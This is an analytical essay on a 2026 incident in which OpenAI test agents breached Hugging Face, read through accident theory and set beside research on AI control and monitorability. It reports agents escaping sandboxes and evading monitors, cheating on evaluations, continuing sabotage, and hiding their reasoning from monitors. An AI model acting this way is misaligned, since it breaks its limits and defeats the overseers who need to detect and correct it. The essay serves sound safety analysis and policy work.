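Barkett and colleagues treat the incident as one sign of a slower process in AI companies, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. An organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal practice. Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms that drive it:

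- **Production pressure.** People who want to go faster no longer have to show that it is safe. People who want to slow down have to show that it isn't.
- **False assurance from prior success.** The organisation treats the absence of disaster as proof of safety.
- **Structural secrecy.** Warnings get stuck between departments because of the way the organisation divides its work, even if nobody hides them.
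- **Erosion of independent oversight.** Outside inspectors come to depend on the organisation they inspect.

Barkett and colleagues mention the Hugging Face attack only briefly, as evidence that danger from AI systems that pass their tests is no longer hypothetical. The later record supports structural secrecy best. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the crash in July did not know about the message board or its importance, although an internal team had seen agents use it in May and the responders of 27 June had traced it. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) explains how this could happen. A researcher saw odd model behaviour, a security tool detected suspicious network activity, and the people running the store saw a crashed service. Each group had a reasonable response to its own part of the problem.

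The decision to restart on 7 July looks like false assurance, because OpenAI treated the repair of one service as a reason to continue the whole test. Production pressure is harder to establish, because neither OpenAI nor METR explains why the tests had to resume so soon. The limits on METR's work show how much outside oversight depends on a company's consent, but they came after the attack and so cannot have caused it.

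The time scale also fits poorly. NASA engineers watched damage to the *Challenger*'s seals accumulate over years of successful flights. OpenAI's staff had about six weeks between the first sightings of the message board and the restart, little time for a bad practice to become a habit. Poor communication under time constraints would explain the same facts.

The remedies are useful under either explanation. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff who can halt a deployment without being overruled by the managers under pressure to ship. They also want the company to answer safety objections in writing and outside evaluators to have access that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. Singh applies the first idea to 7 July, arguing that a safety team should have to review the findings of both researchers and security staff before a test restarts, with the power to refuse and a duty to record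 its reasons.

### A position between security and alignment

Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately, and with the safety researchers that preventing such incidents is urgent. They think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear in law. But they add that liability does not solve the technical problem.

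They would spend additional money on control rather than alignment. By control they mean security designed for AI agents and meant to work even if the agents misbehave. They ask for research into better methods, tools that make existing methods usable, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also prefer to pace frontier AI development through standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

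Kapoor and Narayanan say that known control methods would have prevented the attack. The most specific evidence is OpenAI's finding that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI says it used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its own review. If the current system benefited from this, the test shows only that it can catch an attack its designers have already studied.

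They also list what they got wrong in 2025. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model is released, while a company is developing and testing it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They gave too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how quickly it could improve in a field such as hacking.

They still defend their claim that dangerous behaviour will show itself gradually, because these agents attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The incident supports this only in part. The public did get a warning, and the harm was limited. But they had expected a dangerous system to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. This model had no job and was supposed to be sealed off, and the victim was the first company to raise the alarm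 publicly.

### Perrow's definition, point by point

The incident clearly meets the condition of several failures. The attack needed unsolvable tasks, a model trained to persist, a shared store with unknown flaws, access keys that users had left exposed, weaknesses at Hugging Face, and monitoring that OpenAI had not extended to the tests. OpenAI calls the result a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also says that closing the monitoring gap alone would have given staff a chance to stop the rest.

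**An unexpected interaction.** The record of the May events also supports this. The designers provided the store so that agents could install software, but the agents used it to talk to one another. The link between ExploitGym and Hugging Face was not part of the design either. It came from agents guessing what another company might have on its servers, and it was as unplanned as the path the oil took on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*.

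By July the interaction was no longer new. Agents had already used the store to communicate and to reach the internet. In May, others had used exposed keys on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no link between this and the attack. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the attack was foreseeable, as does California in the lawsuit it filed on 16 November. The events of May and June support this argument.

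The evidence that operators could not follow events is mixed. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, its security staff did not know what their agents had done. METR's researchers had the records but needed AI to read them. However, the responders of 27 June correctly worked out what the agents were doing within the network, and the internal team had seen them go online in May. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked a fact that no instrument gave them, whereas different people at OpenAI had the necessary facts at different times. That is more a failure of communication than a limit on what anyone could understand.

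**No time to step in.** The record suggests there was time to step in. The agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, about 76 hours later. Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious warning and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss the warning in another 30. At that speed, an alert on the first day would have let staff pause the agents about three days before they extracted the secrets. OpenAI's next alarm about the agents came on 19 July, so the failure was in detection rather than in the speed of the response.

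OpenAI could also have stopped the test without causing damage, which is not true of a reactor, whose core stays hot after a shutdown. On 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running at once for reasons METR could not determine. The attack lost most of its force before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

Events moved faster once the agents were inside. They posted the first stolen keys to the message board 26 minutes after obtaining them, and about 11 hours later they were running their own commands on the servers. This happened on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day. For Hugging Face, the coupling was fairly tight, but loose enough for a person on duty to act.

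The incident also fails Perrow's requirement that everyone tried hard to play safe. He excused the missed warnings before Three Mile Island because they were lost among many other reports. OpenAI had only a handful of alarms about one service within six weeks, and it says that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. By Perrow's standards, the July breach was probably a preventable accident, in which people restarted a system that had just failed in much the same way.

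## Whether the theory's assumptions hold for frontier models

The July breach fits Perrow's definition poorly, perhaps partly because he developed it for industrial plants. A plant's valves and pumps have no aims. The plant stays in one place, keeps much the same design for decades, and has instruments that engineers can check and replace. Frontier models differ on all of these points, which affects both how likely accidents are and which proposals can still work.

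### Parts that pursue aims

In Perrow's theory, safeguards fail together by coincidence, but safeguards that are adequate against random faults can be nearly useless against an agent searching for a way through. Suppose a random fault has a 1% chance of getting past each of three independent safeguards. It gets past all three one time in a million. An agent that can try 300 different methods on each safeguard, each with the same 1% chance, has a 95% chance of getting past any one safeguard and about an 86% chance of getting past all three. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the failed attempts, which would often set off alarms.

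In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable models are more likely to fail by steadily pursuing goals that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal. The paper came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme and appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

To measure this, the researchers gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average:

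Error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes vary with no consistent bias. The table applies the formula to made-up answers to a question whose right answer is 10.

| Four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
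| 12, 16, 12, 16 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 9.9, 10.1, 9.9, 10.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

A model with a fixed wrong goal would look like the first row, and a hot mess like the third.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

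Their clearest result is that errors scatter more the longer a model reasons or the more actions it takes. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, they split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As model size increased, the models improved faster at learning the right target than at reaching it reliably.

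Hägele and colleagues forecast a future in which AIs "sometimes cause industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In a blog post about their paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down.

An AI whose errors varied randomly from one attempt to the next would suit Perrow's theory well, because its errors, like a valve's failures, would serve no goal. Backups would also help. When researchers averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, so the average of ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of one. Bias did not fall at all, so backups cannot remove errors that models share. Averaging is also impractical for an agent whose actions are irreversible, such as deleting a customer's records.

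### Objections to the forecast

The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how dangerous the model is. For example, the model in the last row of the table is almost always right, yet its error-incoherence is 1, the same as that of the erratic model above it. A very capable system could get the same score and still be effective at something harmful.

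Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that scattered errors would still be safer, because a goal the model was not trained to pursue would then vary from copy to copy and over time. Sohl-Dickstein also conceded that the original blog post was sloppy in parts, and the team revised it. The two sides disagree about whether most of the experiments show errors becoming more scattered as models grow. They disagree less about task length, where the critic accepts that the paper had an honest result to report. But the models date from the summer of 2025, and results from multiple-choice tests may not hold for agents that work for days.

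In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (2026), Jennifer Kinne, a research compliance specialist at Harvard, accepts the bias measurements but rejects the advice drawn from them that organisations should focus on preventing accidents rather than constraining misaligned goals. Measuring bias requires a known right answer, which benchmarks supply but which an organisation using AI in changing conditions often lacks. Kinne is most worried about "epistemic drift", in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass the usual checks while becoming steadily less accurate. For example, a model that advises on drug doses might keep giving the same confident advice after new evidence showed it was wrong.

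The formula can describe drift as a growing bias, but nobody has an up-to-date answer key to measure it against. Kinne is therefore right that a hospital can't learn which failures to guard against from a study of benchmark errors. But the paper's advice is less one-sided than Kinne suggests, since Hägele and colleagues also want more research on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not want. Kinne also has a commercial interest, as the founder of a company with a method for detecting drift.

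### Failures with a direction

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found many errors that serve a goal. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must find a hidden code by hacking within stated limits. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the test software for the answer. They often tried several of these methods.

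In one case, staff had accidentally set up an impossible task. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure design. The model was not merely confused, since it kept looking for another way in.

These cases limit what the hot mess paper's forecast covers, but do not contradict it. Hägele and colleagues separate two sources of bias. A model may depart from its training objective, or that objective may differ from what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was small in their tasks, but worry that where it is large, it will come to dominate the error as models improve. The July attack is an example of the second gap, since OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch.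 The forecast is therefore about goals that nobody trained for, and offers little evidence about the kind of failure that has already done damage.

Accidents are more likely when an AI agent has goals, because it can find a rare combination of weaknesses that would occur in an industrial plant only by chance. This also weakens proposals that rely on adding more safeguards, such as having several models check the same payment. Narrow permissions and separate systems are more reliable because they limit an agent whatever its goal.

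The theory's defenders can reply that plants have always had parts with their own aims, because people work in them. Kroll and colleagues reject the assumption that AI is so novel that safety science has to start again, and they count staff, managers and incentives as parts of the system. Companies already know how to limit the harm a dishonest employee can do, for instance by requiring two people to approve a payment. That experience is useful for AI agents, but an agent could try hundreds of methods overnight or work with a thousand copies of itself, which an employee can't do.

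### A site and a boundary

When the core melted at Three Mile Island, a building contained most of the radioactive material. A frontier model has no equivalent barrier. Its sandbox is software, which a model skilled at hacking may be able to break, and the model can run in many places at once.

Reactors of the same design also share flaws, but the conditions that trigger a flaw arise separately at each plant, perhaps years apart. Copies of a model can encounter those conditions on the same day. If a flaw causes harm once in a million tasks and the copies together perform five million tasks a day, it causes harm about five times a day. Running many copies therefore turns rare failures into regular ones, but it also gives people more chances to notice them.

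Even an organisation whose purpose is safety, without a company's commercial deadlines, can misjudge where a test ends. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts an incident that the institute reported in August. It had given agents internet access for a hacking test, to match the tools that a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside their task.

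If a model that runs only on its developer's servers turns out to be dangerous, the developer can switch off every customer's access at once, which can make withdrawal easier than a product recall. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are published, and the developer may not know who has a copy.

Kinne cites a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, which found that 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. A developer could offer a model only through its own servers for a year before publishing the weights. If frontier models followed the same pattern as the devices, the delay would catch 43% of the problems serious enough for a recall.

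Published weights weaken every proposal that depends on officials being able to find the operator. A regulator can order a laboratory to shut a model down, but can't order thousands of unknown users to do the same. The developer can't report incidents that happen on other people's computers, and a court may find that the person who ran the model has no money. Openness can also help defenders, as it did when Hugging Face analysed the July attack. Any restriction on weights has to come before publication. Afterwards, only measures that protect potential victims still work.

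### A design that lasts

Accident investigators usually assume that the system they study will still exist when they finish. A report on the valve that stuck at Davis-Besse could have protected Three Mile Island, which had the same type of valve. Frontier models change too fast for this to work well. On 3 September 2026, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a successor to one of the models involved.

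Evidence about one model may not apply to the next. In another set of tests, AISI placed models in the role of research agents inside an AI company and checked whether they would continue sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time. Opus 4.7 never did. AISI also found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and thinks that the details of training matter a great deal. This suggests that developers can change the behaviour.

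Kroll and colleagues describe how an inference from past performance failed in aviation. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX 8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences, which the company did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. AI companies also reason from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed its models as of mid-July, claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It lists as one limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

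Because frontier models are replaced quickly, a clean record is also very weak evidence that they are safe. Suppose that 100 reactors of one design run for 30 years without a serious accident. That is 3,000 reactor-years. If the true risk per reactor were above 0.1% a year, the chance of such a record would be less than 5%. Now suppose that ten developers each run a model for six months without a serious accident and then replace it. That is five developer-years, and by the same test the true risk could be as high as 45% a year. Pooling the records of successive models would give more years, but only by assuming that the models are equally dangerous.

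Outside checks also take time. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October and 5 November, more than three months after the date the report described. In the later one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. When a warning arrives months late, the developer may already have replaced the model.

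Evaluators can test only the models they receive. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get access to new models from either company, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. AISI's December results include a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, so it did not lose access altogether. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that some dangers arise during development.

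Sienicki and Sienicki express the general worry as a gap, G = C<sub>AI</sub> − C<sub>control</sub>, between what AI can do and what people can do to control it. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is already inadequate. A regulator therefore can't use the formula to decide when to act.

Replacing models rapidly makes accidents more likely, because each new model can bring failures that nobody has studied. It damages insurance most, since insurers set premiums from past losses. It also shortens the useful life of incident reports about a particular model's behaviour, though reports about the systems around a model stay useful for longer. For example, the advice not to let a test environment share a password with the package store will still be good after every 2026 model has been retired. Rapid replacement also strengthens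 the case for pacing, as long as developers use the extra time to study the models they have.

### Instruments that engineers can trust

Perrow never assumed that operators could see everything, and Three Mile Island had no gauge for the water level around the core. But engineers could work out afterwards what was missing and install it. A water gauge also gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is present, whereas a frontier model may behave differently when it is being tested.

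An AI agent's written reasoning, the text it produces while it works through a task, is the nearest thing it has to a gauge. Companies often use a second AI model to monitor this text, the agent's actions, or both. In the cheating tests, AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the rule they were breaking. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. When researchers asked afterwards, models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

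*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems might change. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

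A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the December results. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to.

In another test, AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards, and the result shows what the model can do when asked, not how often it would do so unprompted.

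The institute still considers monitoring useful. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and models struggled to keep a topic out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. Long tasks may therefore remain easier to monitor than short ones, which matters because Hägele and colleagues found the most erratic errors in long tasks. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In response to such results, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, people will have fewer ways to confirm that the models are safer.

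In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low in July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

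A reactor's capacity for harm depends mostly on how much fuel it holds, and stays much the same for decades. But if an AI model is safe mainly because it cannot do enough damage, that protection shrinks with each more capable model its developer trains. A regulator should therefore not use one model's low rating as the starting point for rating the next.

Poor visibility makes accidents more likely because failures take longer to detect, and detection time is the first term in the containment condition. Pauses and human review lose much of their value if the reviewer cannot tell what the agent is doing. Incident reporting also becomes less effective, as does liability when a victim must prove why a model acted as it did. Speed limits and restricted permissions do not depend on understanding the model. A government could tie restrictions to monitoring, for example by barring a developer from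 giving a model more independence than its monitors have proved able to handle.

### Replays, bulk tests and quick repairs

AI failures are also easier to investigate in some ways than accidents at the plants Perrow studied. Developers can often rerun a failed task from the start, change one thing and compare the results, as OpenAI did when it repeated its hacking test with the instructions that ChatGPT uses. Investigators at Three Mile Island could not repeat the accident to see which of the four failures mattered most. An AI agent's actions also leave a record. AISI uses an automated monitor to read such records in bulk, and its staff improved the monitor by checking it against examples of cheating they had found by hand.

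Copies also make it easy to repeat a test, which gives testers evidence about rare failures that no reactor operator could collect. For one experiment, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to every question in a science benchmark. The repeated attempts that help an agent search for a weakness also help the people testing it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, testers who repeat the situation 300 times have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. With 3,000 runs, they have the same chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

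A model may recognise that it is in a bulk test, and AISI asks readers to treat its sabotage results cautiously for this reason. Repeating a test 3,000 times doesn't help if the model behaves differently outside it. Bulk tests also usually cover one model in a setting the testers built, so they can miss the unforeseen connections that cause normal accidents. Replays and bulk tests are therefore best at finding component failures, which is still a large benefit because component failures are more common.

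Repairs can be fast. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. Changing the physical equipment in a fleet of power stations would take far longer. Fast repairs make incident reporting more valuable, because a lesson can reach every hosted copy of a model soon after somebody learns it.

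But AISI repaired its agents' surroundings rather than the agents themselves. The effects of changing a model are less predictable, and Kinne points out that every update may shift its behaviour in ways that earlier checks did not cover. A developer that patches a model weekly therefore has to test it weekly. A patch also reaches only the copies that somebody chooses to update.
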